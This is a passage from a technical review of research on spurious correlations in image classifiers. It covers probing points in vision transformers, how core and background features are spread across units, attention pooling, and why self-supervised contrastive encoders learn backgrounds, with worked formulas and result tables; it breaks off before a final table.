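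Earlier studies disagreed about which layer of a large pretrained transformer to use. In a much larger comparison, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted almost 90,000 probes to 15 vision transformers with 22 million to 7 billion weights, on 18 datasets. Each transformer block contains an attention module, which combines information from different parts of the image, and a feedforward module, which processes each part separately. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight points in every block and compared them with the usual choice, the output of the last block.

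The table gives average accuracies for the models with 307 million weights. The last two columns show the gain, in percentage points, from always using the activations inside the last feedforward module and from using the best point in the network.

| Model | Training | Output of last block (%) | Last feedforward activations | Best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Class labels | 66.0 | +2.3 | +4.4 |
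| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 78.0 | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 79.8 | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| AIMv2 | Predicting the next part of the input | 79.4 | +0.7 | +1.8 |

Choosing the right module mattered more than choosing the right depth. On average across all models and datasets, using the ordinary block output at its best depth recovered 31.9% of the possible gain, while the fixed alternative recovered 41.9% without any search. Feedforward activations were the best module in 64.8% of cases, most often at the last layer. The final block of a transformer therefore often contains information that is less accessible in its output.

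These gains are upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the best point by its test accuracy. The feedforward activations usually have more dimensions than the block output, so the probes are again unequal in size. Odonnat and colleagues also averaged over the image patches and left out the class token, which many transformers use for classification. This may have put the last layer of the supervised ViT at a disadvantage.

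Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with five types of corruption at increasing strength. As the corruption grew stronger, the best point for a probe moved earlier in the network and its advantage over the last layer increased. This agrees with Uselis and Oh's results for corrupted images. Models pretrained on more data gained less from probing before the last layer, although the model families also differ in other ways.

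They also probed a pretrained model before and after fine-tuning it on the later task's data. Before fine-tuning, intermediate layers did best when the new images differed greatly from the pretraining data. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers. The test measured average accuracy. In Uselis and Oh's ResNets, average accuracy also tends to rise with depth, even when the last representation gives the worst results for minority groups.

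## Whether core and spurious features share the same units

The way the last convolutional stage arranges core and spurious features affects what a new classification head can remove. The head receives one number, often called a unit, for each feature map, or channel. If some units respond only to birds and others only to water, the head can give the water units zero weight. If the same units respond to both, which researchers call entanglement, removing the water feature is harder but not always impossible.

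Take two units, and write b for the strength of the bird pattern in an image and w for the strength of the water pattern:

r₁ = b + w

r₂ = b − w

Suppose two units respond to a bird signal b and a water signal w as r₁ = b + w and r₂ = b − w. Each unit responds equally strongly to both signals, but a head that weights the units equally ignores the water, because r₁ + r₂ = 2b. The two features share units but lie in different directions, so different combinations of the units isolate them. If r₂ were b + 0.9w instead, the head would have to compute 10r₂ − 9r₁ to recover b. These large opposing weights would multiply independent noise in the units by about 13, so a head fitted to a few hundred images with a penalty on large weights would probably keep some of the water signal. If both units were b + w, no choice of weights could separate the features.

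Some remedies depend on which of these cases holds. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) corrects each channel separately with the formula t(x) = a(x − m) + m, where a = 0 makes the channel constant and a = 1 leaves it unchanged. Its derivation assigns core and spurious features to separate channels. In a mixed channel, the same factor would shrink both. *NeuronTune* (2025) assumes that each unit generally mixes the two, and states that a unit its method marks as biased does not represent only spurious features.

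### The Core Effect Percentage

In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang measure this mixing by changing one part of an image at a time. For an image x, they replace the core part with that of another image and record how much an output f changes. They then do the same with the spurious part:

E_core = ‖f(x) − f(x with a different core part)‖₁

E_spu = ‖f(x) − f(x with a different spurious part)‖₁

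The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute changes. The Core Effect Percentage (CEP) is the average over images of

100 × E_core / (E_core + E_spu)

Here f can be a single position in a feature map, a whole map, a pooled unit or the network's final prediction. A value near 100% means only the core part matters, near 0% means only the spurious part matters, and near 50% means both matter equally.

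The next table gives a worked example for a feature map with two positions, one over the digit in a Dominoes image and one over the vehicle.

| | Digit position | Vehicle position | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Different vehicle | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Different digit | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| CEP (%) | 0 | 100 | 57 |

Each position responds to only one feature, but the average across positions responds to both. In the last column, changing the vehicle moves the average by 2 and changing the digit moves it by 1.5, so the vehicle's share of the combined change is 2/3.5, or 57%.

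Chew and Wang found the same pattern in a ResNet-18 that they trained from random weights on a ten-class version of Dominoes, where the digit matched the class in about 95% of images. Many of the 512 final feature maps had a CEP near 50%, but individual positions within them often had a CEP close to 0% or 100%. Average pooling then merged these positions into mixed units.

They also computed the CEP of the final prediction. All the retrained versions in the table below used the same 1,000 images, in which the digit did not predict the class.

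| Network | CEP of the prediction (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.9 |
| New head | 81.6 |
| New head with an extra layer | 83.0 |
| New head and new last convolution | 85.7 |
| Attention pooling and new head | 95.2 |
| Trained without the correlation | 95.6 |

These figures are not accuracies. The last row is a practical ceiling, because even a network whose training didn't reward learning the digits responds slightly when one changes. Last-layer retraining closes slightly less than half the gap to that ceiling.

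### Attention pooling

Attention pooling covers nearly all of it. Chew and Wang replace the plain average over positions with

hⱼ = Σₚ aⱼₚ mⱼₚ

where mⱼₚ is the value of map j at position p, and the weights aⱼₚ depend on the image. A small attention module calculates the weights by comparing the content at each position with a set of learned vectors. It receives no information about where a position lies, so it has to find the object by its appearance. This differs from Uselis and Oh's probes on unpooled maps, which give each position the same weight in every image and cannot follow a bird around the picture.

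The convolutional layers stay frozen, and only the attention module and the head learn from the balanced images. When Chew and Wang trained the module to predict the digit instead of the object, the CEP fell to 6.1%, so the same feature maps supported an almost pure classifier of either the object or the digit. Retraining the last convolution adjusts substantially more weights but achieved less, so the number of adjustable weights does not explain the attention module's advantage.

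Dominoes suits this method unusually well, because the digit and the object never overlap and most positions in the final maps mainly carry information about one or the other. Attention pooling removed almost all of the digit's influence, but accuracy on images that contradict the correlation rose only from 75.6% to 79.0%. Most of the remaining errors probably occur because the network recognises the objects poorly, which no change to the pooling can fix.

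The table gives the results for all six datasets, again with a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. The accuracies, in per cent, are averages over the minority groups, so they cannot be compared with the worst-group accuracies of other studies. Spawrious contains AI-generated pictures of dog breeds in different landscapes, and Spuco-Animals contains pictures of birds and dogs against misleading backgrounds. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car.

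| Dataset | Standard training | New head | Attention pooling and new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| Spawrious | 89.2 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| UrbanCars | 73.0 | 87.1 | 89.7 |
| Waterbirds | 67.4 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| CelebA | 90.8 | 96.2 | 97.4 |

Attention pooling improved most on an ordinary new head where the spurious feature was in a different part of the picture from the core feature. On CelebA, where hair colour and gender overlap on the face, the gain of 1.2 points was within the variation between runs. On Colored MNIST, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, attention pooling did no better than the ordinary head.

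Waterbirds doesn't fit this pattern. Its backgrounds are as separate from the animals as those in Spuco-Animals, but the gain is only 1.3 points. A ResNet trained from random weights learns little about birds from this dataset, so the attention module may have little to select. Uselis and Oh found almost no difference between probes before and after pooling when they used ImageNet weights and balanced data. Pooling mixes the features, but on Waterbirds a linear head trained on balanced data seems able to correct for most of the mixing.

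### Directions in pretrained representations

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tested whether deleting units can remove information about the background. They used three networks not trained on Waterbirds: a ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network called RegNetY, and DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer. For each unit, they computed a heatmap of how strongly each pixel influenced it, then scored the unit by subtracting the average over background pixels from the average over bird pixels. They kept the highest-scoring units and fitted a linear classifier on them, using the original, skewed training images.

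Keeping only some of the units, anywhere from 50 to about 260 of 2,048, helped for the ResNet-50. Keeping a subset also helped for RegNetY, but it made the results worse for DINOv2. The scores of DINOv2's units also varied less, so most of them probably respond to both bird and background.

A random rotation of the representation served as a control. It replaces each unit with a mixture of all the units but loses no information, so any linear classifier on the old units has an exact equivalent on the new ones. If the original units were no more specialised than random mixtures, selecting the best units should work equally well after the rotation. It worked much worse for the ResNet-50 and RegNetY, so their units are partly specialised. This is plausible because operations such as ReLU act on each unit separately, which gives single units a role that arbitrary directions don't have.

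Darbinyan and colleagues then looked for better directions than the original units. They trained a linear encoder to split the representation into three parts, one that predicts the bird, one that predicts the background and one for everything else. A linear decoder reconstructed the original representation from all three, and a penalty discouraged statistical dependence between the bird and background parts. They used the group labels in training and repeated images from the small groups so that all four groups had equal weight. The table shows the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracies in per cent.

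| Input to the linear classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All units | 60.2 |
| 100 most bird-focused units | 67.7 |
| 300 most bird-focused units after a random rotation | 55.8 |
| 20 main directions of variation in the whole representation | 51.3 |
| Bird part of the split | 78.7 |
| 20 main directions of variation in the bird part | 81.7 |

A linear classifier on a linear encoder's output is also a linear classifier on the original units. The rise from 60.2% to 81.7% therefore shows that much better weights existed for those units, and that bird and background differ more clearly in direction than in which units they use. The fourth row agrees with Holstege and colleagues' finding that the directions of greatest variation tend to encode the background.

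Darbinyan and colleagues report an upper bound of 82.9%, obtained by fitting classifiers to images with equal numbers of each background. This bound applies to their fitting procedure rather than to the representation. They used no penalty on the weights, and Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.7% with a penalised head on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Darbinyan and colleagues' main comparison also lacks an ordinary linear classifier fitted to the rebalanced training images, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from splitting the representation and how much from rebalancing the images.

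### Labelling units by hand

Singla and Feizi asked people to decide whether units were core or spurious. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to the pixels, because the units of such networks are easier to interpret. For each of 232 classes, they took the five units that contributed most to the class score, giving 1,160 class-unit pairs. For each pair, five crowd workers saw the five images of the class that activated the unit most, with heatmaps, and versions of the images altered to activate it more. The workers judged whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background.

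The majority chose the main object for 1,000 pairs and one of the other two answers for 160. For 93 of the classes, at least one of the five units was spurious, and for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt" all five were. The labels apply to class-unit pairs because the same unit can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, one unit for food contributes to both "plate" and "ice cream". Deleting it because it is spurious for plates could make the network worse at recognising ice cream.

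For each labelled pair, Singla and Feizi collected the 65 training images of the class that activated the unit most. This produced Salient ImageNet, a dataset of 52,521 images with heatmaps that mark core and spurious regions. To check the heatmaps for the 160 spurious pairs, they asked workers to compare the five images in each set that activated the unit most with the five that activated it least. For 152 of the pairs (95%), the majority of workers saw the same visual feature in both groups.

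Researchers can test any classifier by adding random noise to the regions marked in the dataset. A standard ResNet-50 with 95.4% accuracy on the class "drake" lost at least 41.5 points when the noise was on a spurious region such as the water, and at most 4.6 points when it was on a core region such as the head. Averaged over all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core ones. These tests show that the networks depend on parts of the picture, but they don't show that separate units inside the networks encode those parts.

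The labels are also weak evidence that each unit responds to only one kind of feature. Workers had to pick one answer, so a unit that responds to both object and background gets the label of whichever is more visible. The images that activate a unit most strongly can also hide its weaker response. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small network on simple shapes, with squares often on the left. The six images that scored highest for "square" were all large squares and showed no preferred position. Among six images with middling scores, three showed other shapes on the left. They examined output scores instead of penultimate units, and six images is a tiny sample, but a label based on five top images could miss a weaker response in the same way.

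Five units per class also cover only part of what a normal head uses. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021), an ordinary ImageNet head on a ResNet-50 had 74.0% accuracy with all units, 58.5% with only the ten highest-weighted units for each class, and still 55.2% without those ten. For a network trained to resist harmful pixel changes, like Singla and Feizi's, accuracy was 61.2% with all units and 29.0% with only the top ten. Wong and colleagues could fit accurate heads that used only 20 to 30 units per class, and those units would be easier to label thoroughly. Singla and Feizi found more spurious units at ranks four and five than at the top, so checking lower-ranked units would probably reveal others.

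### Separate groups of units

The clearest evidence for separate units comes from artificial data. In one experiment in *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel generated strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature was the product of ten inputs, the spurious feature was the product of four others, and the two agreed in 90% of the strings. A network with 100 hidden units learned the spurious feature first. Its units then divided into a group with large weights on the spurious inputs and a group that gradually developed large weights on the core inputs.

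Their theory offers a reason for the division. Let λ be the share of examples in which the two features agree. Once part of the network predicts the label as well as the spurious feature allows, the training signal for the core feature in the rest of the network falls to

4λ(1 − λ)

of what it would be without the correlation. This is 36% when λ is 0.9 and 19% when λ is 0.95. Units whose weights are already concentrated on the spurious inputs get no signal at all to learn the core feature, so other units have to learn it. However, the proofs assume that the network has already divided into two parts, and Qiu and colleagues say it would be hard to prove that the parts stay separate.

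In this setting, a new head helps by putting less weight on spurious units. Before retraining, the average head weight was 1.53 for core units and 0.97 for spurious units. Retraining on balanced data lowered these averages to 0.57 and 0.01. Even retraining on the original skewed data lowered the average for spurious units to 0.16.

Qiu and colleagues looked for the same division in a ResNet-50 trained on images. Using balanced data, they fitted one new head to predict the core feature and another to predict the spurious one, then counted the units with large weights in each. They also measured how well the core head worked without the shared units. Their scores are the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which the table converts into accuracies. The random-choice column was calculated for this report from the counts and the network's 2,048 units.

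| Dataset | Core units | Spurious units | Shared units | Shared if chosen at random | Core accuracy (%) | Without shared units (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 | 91.7 | 89.0 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 | 90.2 | 90.0 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 | 90.7 | 89.6 |

Core and spurious heads share few units, mainly because each head uses few units. Two heads with randomly chosen units would share about as few, so the small overlap doesn't support Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that the network has two distinct groups of units.

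A unit can also respond to a feature even if its weight is small. Many units may respond to the background, and a background head needs only some of them. The Dominoes results could therefore be true of the same network as those of Chew and Wang, who measured how units respond to changes in the image and found many mixed units, although the two studies also trained on different versions of the dataset.

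How much core and spurious features use separate units depends on the data and the network. Separate units are most likely when the two features come from different inputs and a small network learns one well before the other, as with the strings. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet have partly specialised units, at least for birds and backgrounds. Units are much more mixed in a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on Dominoes, and DINOv2 showed no clear specialisation. When the spurious feature is a background or a nearby object, the features are easier to separate by position than by unit, until pooling combines the positions. Position can't separate gender or colour from the core feature, so a new head has to rely on directions in activation space.

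### Removing a spurious subnetwork

If a network contains a separate spurious part, a training method might suppress it. Barsbey and colleagues suggest in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that large learning rates do this. Large steps make the network's scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in its spurious predictions, including the wrong ones. In a two-class problem, the loss is log(1 + eᵐ) for an image misclassified by a score difference of m, and log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for one classified correctly by the same difference.

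Suppose 2.5% of the images contradict the correlation. These exceptions account for about 10% of the total loss if m is 1 and 95% if m is 5. In the second case, the training updates work mainly against the spurious feature. With small learning rates, by contrast, the network could keep its spurious part and memorise the exceptions. In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-18, the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training correlated strongly with final accuracy on data without the correlation.

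They also measured how selective single units in the penultimate layer are. For each unit, they take its average output for the class that activates it most, π₁, and its average for the other classes, π₂. Its selectivity is

ρ(π₁ − π₂) / (π₁ + π₂)

where ρ is the share of images from its preferred class that activate it at all. If π₁ is 3, π₂ is 1 and ρ is 0.8, the selectivity is 0.4. Average selectivity for the class rose with the learning rate when they measured it on data without the correlation. This shows that units became better at indicating the class, but a unit can be selective for a class and still respond to the spurious feature. The idea that large updates reset a spurious subnetwork remains an interpretation of these results.

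Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, tried to extract a subnetwork free of spurious features from a finished network. They had no group labels, so they sorted the penultimate representations of the training images into eight clusters. On CelebA, 97.3% of images had the most common gender in their cluster, so the clusters could stand in for the missing labels. Their method then has three steps:

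1. Select about 10% of the training images, with equal numbers from each class and a roughly even spread over the clusters. Include every image that lies in a cluster dominated by another class.
2. Freeze the weights and learn which of them to switch off. The loss rewards correct predictions, few active weights, and similar representations for images of the same class from different clusters. It penalises similar representations within a cluster.
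3. Keep the remaining weights, about half of the total, and fine-tune them on the selected images.

The table shows worst-group accuracies in per cent. The second row is for retraining only the head on the selected images, and the last row is for using true group labels.

| Method | CelebA | Skin lesions | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 49.7 | 34.4 | 74.9 |
| New head, selected images | 67.7 | 48.8 | 75.5 |
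| Subnetwork, selected images | 89.7 | 75.1 | 82.5 |
| New head, group-balanced images | 88.3 | 77.7 | 91.5 |

With the same images, the subnetwork did 7 to 26 points better than a new head, so changing the layers below the head helped. Le and colleagues conclude that the trained network already contained a subnetwork that uses only core features. This is hard to judge because fine-tuning changed the original weights, and choosing which of millions of weights to keep is itself a powerful form of training.

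Even if such a subnetwork exists, it needn't consist of separate units. The method switches off individual weights, so it could turn a unit that responds to both bird and water into a core unit by removing its connections to the water pattern and keeping those to the bird. A new head cannot do this because it only receives the unit's output.

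## Why self-supervised networks pick up spurious features

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from class labels, which reward features that predict the class. Self-supervised training uses no labels, and the resulting encoders can represent a background far better than the object in front of it. This is probably because they are trained to match two altered copies of the same photograph, called views.

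SimCLR, a widely used method of this kind, processes a batch of n images in four steps:

1. Make two views of every image by cropping it at random, resizing the crop, distorting its colours and blurring it.
2. Pass all 2n views through the encoder and then through a projection head, which outputs a vector z for each view.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
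4. Adjust the weights so that each view becomes more similar to its partner than to the other 2n − 2 views.

For view i with partner j, Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, write the loss as

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where the sum covers every view except i itself. The temperature τ controls how much the most similar wrong views count. Suppose the partner has a similarity of 0.9 and the two other views have 0.5 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the more similar of the wrong views contributes 69% of their combined total. At 0.1, it contributes 98%.

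Multiplying the loss by τ splits it into two terms:

−sim(zᵢ, zⱼ) + τ log Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ)

The first term pulls partners together, and the second pushes different images apart.

SimSiam omits the comparison with other images. A small extra network, the predictor, learns to predict the vector of one view from the vector of the other. Each update treats the second vector as a fixed target, which in practice keeps the encoder from giving every image the same vector. Hamidieh and colleagues used SimSiam for most of their experiments because it works without large batches and does better on small datasets.

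Both methods train the encoder to represent properties shared by the two views, whether those properties belong to a bird or to the water behind it. A random crop may keep the water and lose most of the bird. Whether the water is spurious depends on the later task. If the task is to sort photographs by habitat, the water is the core feature and the bird may be the spurious one. An ideal encoder would represent both, and the classification head would then be trained to use whichever is relevant to the task.

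### Easy features suppress others

Chen and colleagues tested whether SimCLR keeps both features when one is easier to match. They placed two handwritten digits on a blank canvas, one always 20 pixels wide and the other between 20 and 80. After training a ResNet-18, they fitted linear probes to images of single digits. The table gives the probes' accuracies in per cent for a SimCLR temperature of 0.2.

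| Width of the second digit | Small digit, supervised | Small digit, SimCLR | Second digit, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| 50 | 99.2 | 87.5 | 99.0 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 24.9 | 99.1 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 20.3 | 99.4 |

In the last row, SimCLR had learned almost nothing about the small digit, because even an untrained network scored about 17% on it. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 raised SimCLR's accuracy on that digit only to 39.9%. The encoder had room for a second digit, since accuracy was still about 99% with eight digits of equal size on the canvas.

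This kind of suppression doesn't require a spurious correlation. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues attached a random number to each image as extra input channels and kept it the same in both views. A few bits kept SimCLR from learning useful features of handwritten digits, and the same happened with photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ten bits distinguish 1,024 numbers, so in a batch of a few hundred images, an encoder could match most pairs of views using the number alone. The extra bits did much less damage to a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input.

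Two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, so an encoder can use colour to match them. SimCLR distorts colours to make this cue unreliable, and without the distortion it learns much worse features. The choice of augmentations therefore partly determines which features the encoder learns. No standard augmentation replaces the background while keeping the object.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove that the loss permits this suppression. With unlimited comparison images, the loss is lowest when the representations of partner images coincide and those of different images spread evenly over a sphere. If colour and shape each vary evenly enough, an encoder can reach this minimum using only colour or only shape. The proof assumes that the features are independent, and it does not establish which solution training will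 find.

They then trained 33 ResNet-18 encoders with different settings on Trifeature, Hermann and Lampinen's dataset of coloured and textured shapes. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better and shape and texture worse. Reducing the loss can therefore make an encoder worse for a later task that depends on shape. Lower temperatures improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. A lower temperature increases the influence of the most similar wrong views, which the encoder's current features fail to separate.

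To avoid this trade-off, Robinson and colleagues subtract a small amount ε from the partner's similarity and add it to all the others. With an ε of 0.1, the similarities in the example above would change from 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The encoder then has to find further differences between the images. This improved results for all three Trifeature features at every temperature they tested. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best setting raised average accuracy only from 80.4% to 81.1%. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) instead learns new features in stages while preserving the earlier ones.

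### Links through the background

Hamidieh and colleagues apply a similar idea to the groups in spurious correlation datasets. They treat every possible view as a point and link two points if the same photograph could produce both, with a strength equal to the probability of generating that pair. A crop of a waterbird on land may show mostly grass and look much like a crop of a landbird on land, so the background links the two groups. Training pulls linked views together, so the encoder will tend to group images by background if links through the background are stronger than links through the class.

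The table gives the estimated links in per cent, averaged over the relevant pairs of groups.

| Dataset | Same spurious feature, different class | Same class, different spurious feature | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.3 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| CelebA | 10.4 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Colored MNIST | 31.6 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| MetaShift | 16.3 | 13.6 | 5.0 |

To estimate the link between two groups, Hamidieh and colleagues represented the groups' training images with CLIP, a large network trained on pictures and captions. They fitted a linear classifier to tell the groups apart and tested it on altered images. They used its error rate as the strength of the link, reasoning that a strong alteration makes an image look as if it came from the other group.

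The error rate also depends on how hard the groups are to separate. Even in unaltered photographs, CLIP's features may make it easier to tell water from land than one kind of bird from another. Subtracting the error on unaltered images would give a better estimate. The alterations also seem to have differed between the two parts of the study. Hamidieh and colleagues say they left out blurring when they measured the links and left out random colour changes when they trained the encoders.

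### The four-group graph

A small model shows what the links imply for the representation. Hamidieh and colleagues' formula swaps two of the symbols in their definitions, so the letters here are different. Let g be the link between two images from the same group, c between images that share only the class, b between images that share only the background, and n between images that share neither. With four groups of equal size, the links form this matrix:

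| | Waterbird, water | Waterbird, land | Landbird, water | Landbird, land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, water | g | c | b | n |
| Waterbird, land | c | g | n | b |
| Landbird, water | b | n | g | c |
| Landbird, land | n | b | c | g |

An eigenvector of this matrix assigns a value to each group such that multiplying by the matrix only rescales the values. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue. The class direction assigns 1 to both waterbird groups and −1 to both landbird groups, or (1, 1, −1, −1). Multiplying the first row by these values gives g + c − b − n, and the other rows give the same number with the matching sign. The background direction is (1, −1, 1, −1). The two eigenvalues are therefore

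λ_class = g + c − b − n

λ_background = g + b − c − n

and their difference is

λ_background − λ_class = 2(b − c)

Hamidieh and colleagues' proof uses the spectral contrastive loss, which is similar to SimCLR's loss but easier to analyse. This loss spreads the groups along each direction in proportion to the square root of that direction's eigenvalue. If the encoder's output has too few dimensions for all the directions, those with the smallest eigenvalues disappear first.

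For Waterbirds, the estimated difference is 2 × (25.3 − 11.2) = 28.2. The study gives no value for g, but 50 is a reasonable choice on this scale because a classifier trying to separate a group from itself would be wrong half the time. The eigenvalues are then 56.3 for the background and 28.1 for the class, and the groups lie about 1.4 times as far apart along the background direction as along the class direction. For CelebA, this distance ratio is only about 1.15.

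### Whether a balanced head can still use the class

Hamidieh and colleagues conclude from the model that a linear classifier trained later will separate images by background. This doesn't follow if the classifier's training data are balanced. The background then predicts the class only half the time, while the class direction separates the classes perfectly, however close together they are along it. The classifier would fail only if the encoder had dropped the class direction or made it too noisy to use.

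Skewed data for the head could also cause the failure, because the head tends to rely on high-variance directions, as Holstege and colleagues describe. In their artificial data, an ordinary linear classifier relied heavily on a spurious feature that matched the class in 90% of examples, and it used random noise to fit the exceptions. Whitening brought worst-group accuracy close to 100% when there were fewer noise dimensions than examples, but it can't restore a direction that the encoder has dropped.

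Skewed pretraining data make the encoder more likely to drop the class direction. The proof assumes equal groups, but Hamidieh and colleagues trained their encoders on the original, skewed images. Suppose 95% of the images follow the correlation, the classes are equally common, and each group counts in proportion to its size. The strongest direction that separates any groups mainly separates waterbirds on water from landbirds on land. Bird and background agree in both of these groups, so a head needs another direction, one that represents the exceptions, to distinguish the two features. With the Waterbirds links, the eigenvalue of that direction is about 0.9, compared with 7.0 on the same scale for the class direction in equal groups. According to this model, balancing the pretraining data should help.

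Hamidieh and colleagues trained each encoder from random weights and then fitted a head on group-balanced data. The table compares the resulting accuracies, in per cent, with those of supervised encoders. Spurious CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs with coloured lines that correlate with the class.

| Dataset | b − c | SimSiam, average | SimSiam, worst group | Supervised, average | Supervised, worst group |
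|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 23.3 | 82.1 | 80.7 | 98.4 | 94.9 |
| Waterbirds | 14.1 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 67.9 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | 6.7 | 81.9 | 77.5 | 91.9 | 81.7 |
| MetaShift | 2.7 | 55.8 | 42.3 | 89.8 | 83.5 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | – | 75.1 | 43.4 | 89.9 | 79.6 |

The Waterbirds result is weak evidence about spurious features. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in every group, so an average of 50.7% means the encoder had barely learned the core feature. Waterbirds is too small for a network starting from random weights to learn much about birds, and the supervised encoder's worst-group accuracy was even lower.

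The encoder did learn the backgrounds. Hamidieh and colleagues repeated their link measurements with the trained encoder's own representations in place of CLIP's. The classifiers were wrong 44.9% of the time when two groups differed only in the bird, but only 9.4% when they differed only in the background. This fits the account of links through the background, but it also fits the simpler explanation that birds are harder to learn than backgrounds from so few images.

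CelebA is a fairer test because it has many more images. The self-supervised encoder, SimSiam, was less accurate there than the supervised one but more even across groups, with a gap between average and worst-group accuracy of 4.4 points rather than 10.2. The head also made a large difference. In a comparison of penalties, adding one on the head's weights raised worst-group accuracy from 66.1% to 77.5%.

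On Spurious CIFAR-10, the gap was 31.7 points with self-supervised training and 10.3 points with supervised training. This is the best evidence that self-supervised training can do more harm than supervised training. But Hamidieh and colleagues left out the random colour changes, so the lines were usually the same colour in both views of an image. Chen and colleagues' work suggests that this would encourage an encoder to rely on colour.

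The measured links don't predict which datasets have the largest gaps between average and worst-group accuracy. Among the four datasets with measured links, Colored MNIST has the largest difference between the two kinds of link and the smallest accuracy gap, while MetaShift has the smallest difference and the largest gap. The comparison is rough because the Waterbirds and MetaShift encoders both performed close to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that stronger background links lead to larger gaps.

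ResNet-50 encoders pretrained on ImageNet did much better. The table gives their worst-group accuracies (%) with a linear head.

| Dataset | SimSiam | SimCLR | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.3 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| CelebA | 84.4 | 87.2 | 79.4 |
| Colored MNIST | 86.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| MetaShift | 69.5 | 79.7 | 83.1 |

SimSiam's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 31 points with an encoder that had not been trained on Waterbirds. The larger network may have contributed, but most of the gain probably came from training on ImageNet, as it did for supervised networks. Self-supervised encoders did better than the supervised one on CelebA but worse on Waterbirds and MetaShift, so neither kind of training is consistently better.

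### Rebalancing the pretraining data

Hamidieh and colleagues also tested whether balancing the groups during pretraining helps an encoder learn better features. They tried three methods: resampling the images to match the group proportions in the validation data, removing images from large groups, and repeating images from small groups. They then fitted the head on balanced data in every case. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent.

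| Dataset | Original data | Matched to validation data | Large groups reduced | Small groups repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 48.0 |
| MetaShift | 42.3 | 38.5 | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Colored MNIST | 80.7 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 75.4 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4 | 35.2 | 29.0 | 24.1 |

In the full results, the Colored MNIST baseline is 80.7% and the figure for repeated images is 75.4%. The paper's summary of these results lists 75.4% as the baseline.

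Repeating small groups helped on CelebA, but every method reduced accuracy on Colored MNIST and Spurious CIFAR-10. The changes on Waterbirds are hard to interpret because the encoder's accuracy was close to chance. Hamidieh and colleagues see the mixed results as support for their theory that background links cause problems even when the groups are equal in size. The loss of variety is another plausible cause. Reducing the large groups discards most of the data when exceptions are rare, and repeating a few images adds no new examples. A fair test would compare balanced and skewed training sets with the same number of distinct images.

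A more direct remedy is to change the links. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses an image generator to make four versions of each training image with random backgrounds, then trains across these versions. In the four-group model, this strengthens the link between images of the same class on different backgrounds, so c rises relative to b. Unlike resampling, the method adds new images, but someone has to know that the background is the spurious feature.

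### Widely used encoders

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that large pretrained encoders make similar mistakes. They used BiLRP, which attributes the similarity of two images' representations to pairs of image regions. When two photographs of fish also showed people, SimCLR, CLIP and the related method Barlow Twins based the similarity on the people. CLIP also matched garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the image, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins used the truck.

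Kauffmann and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to distinguish types of truck and types of fish, and tested them on images where the misleading cue no longer helped. They added a logo to every truck image. For fish, they kept only images with people and rebalanced the classes. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

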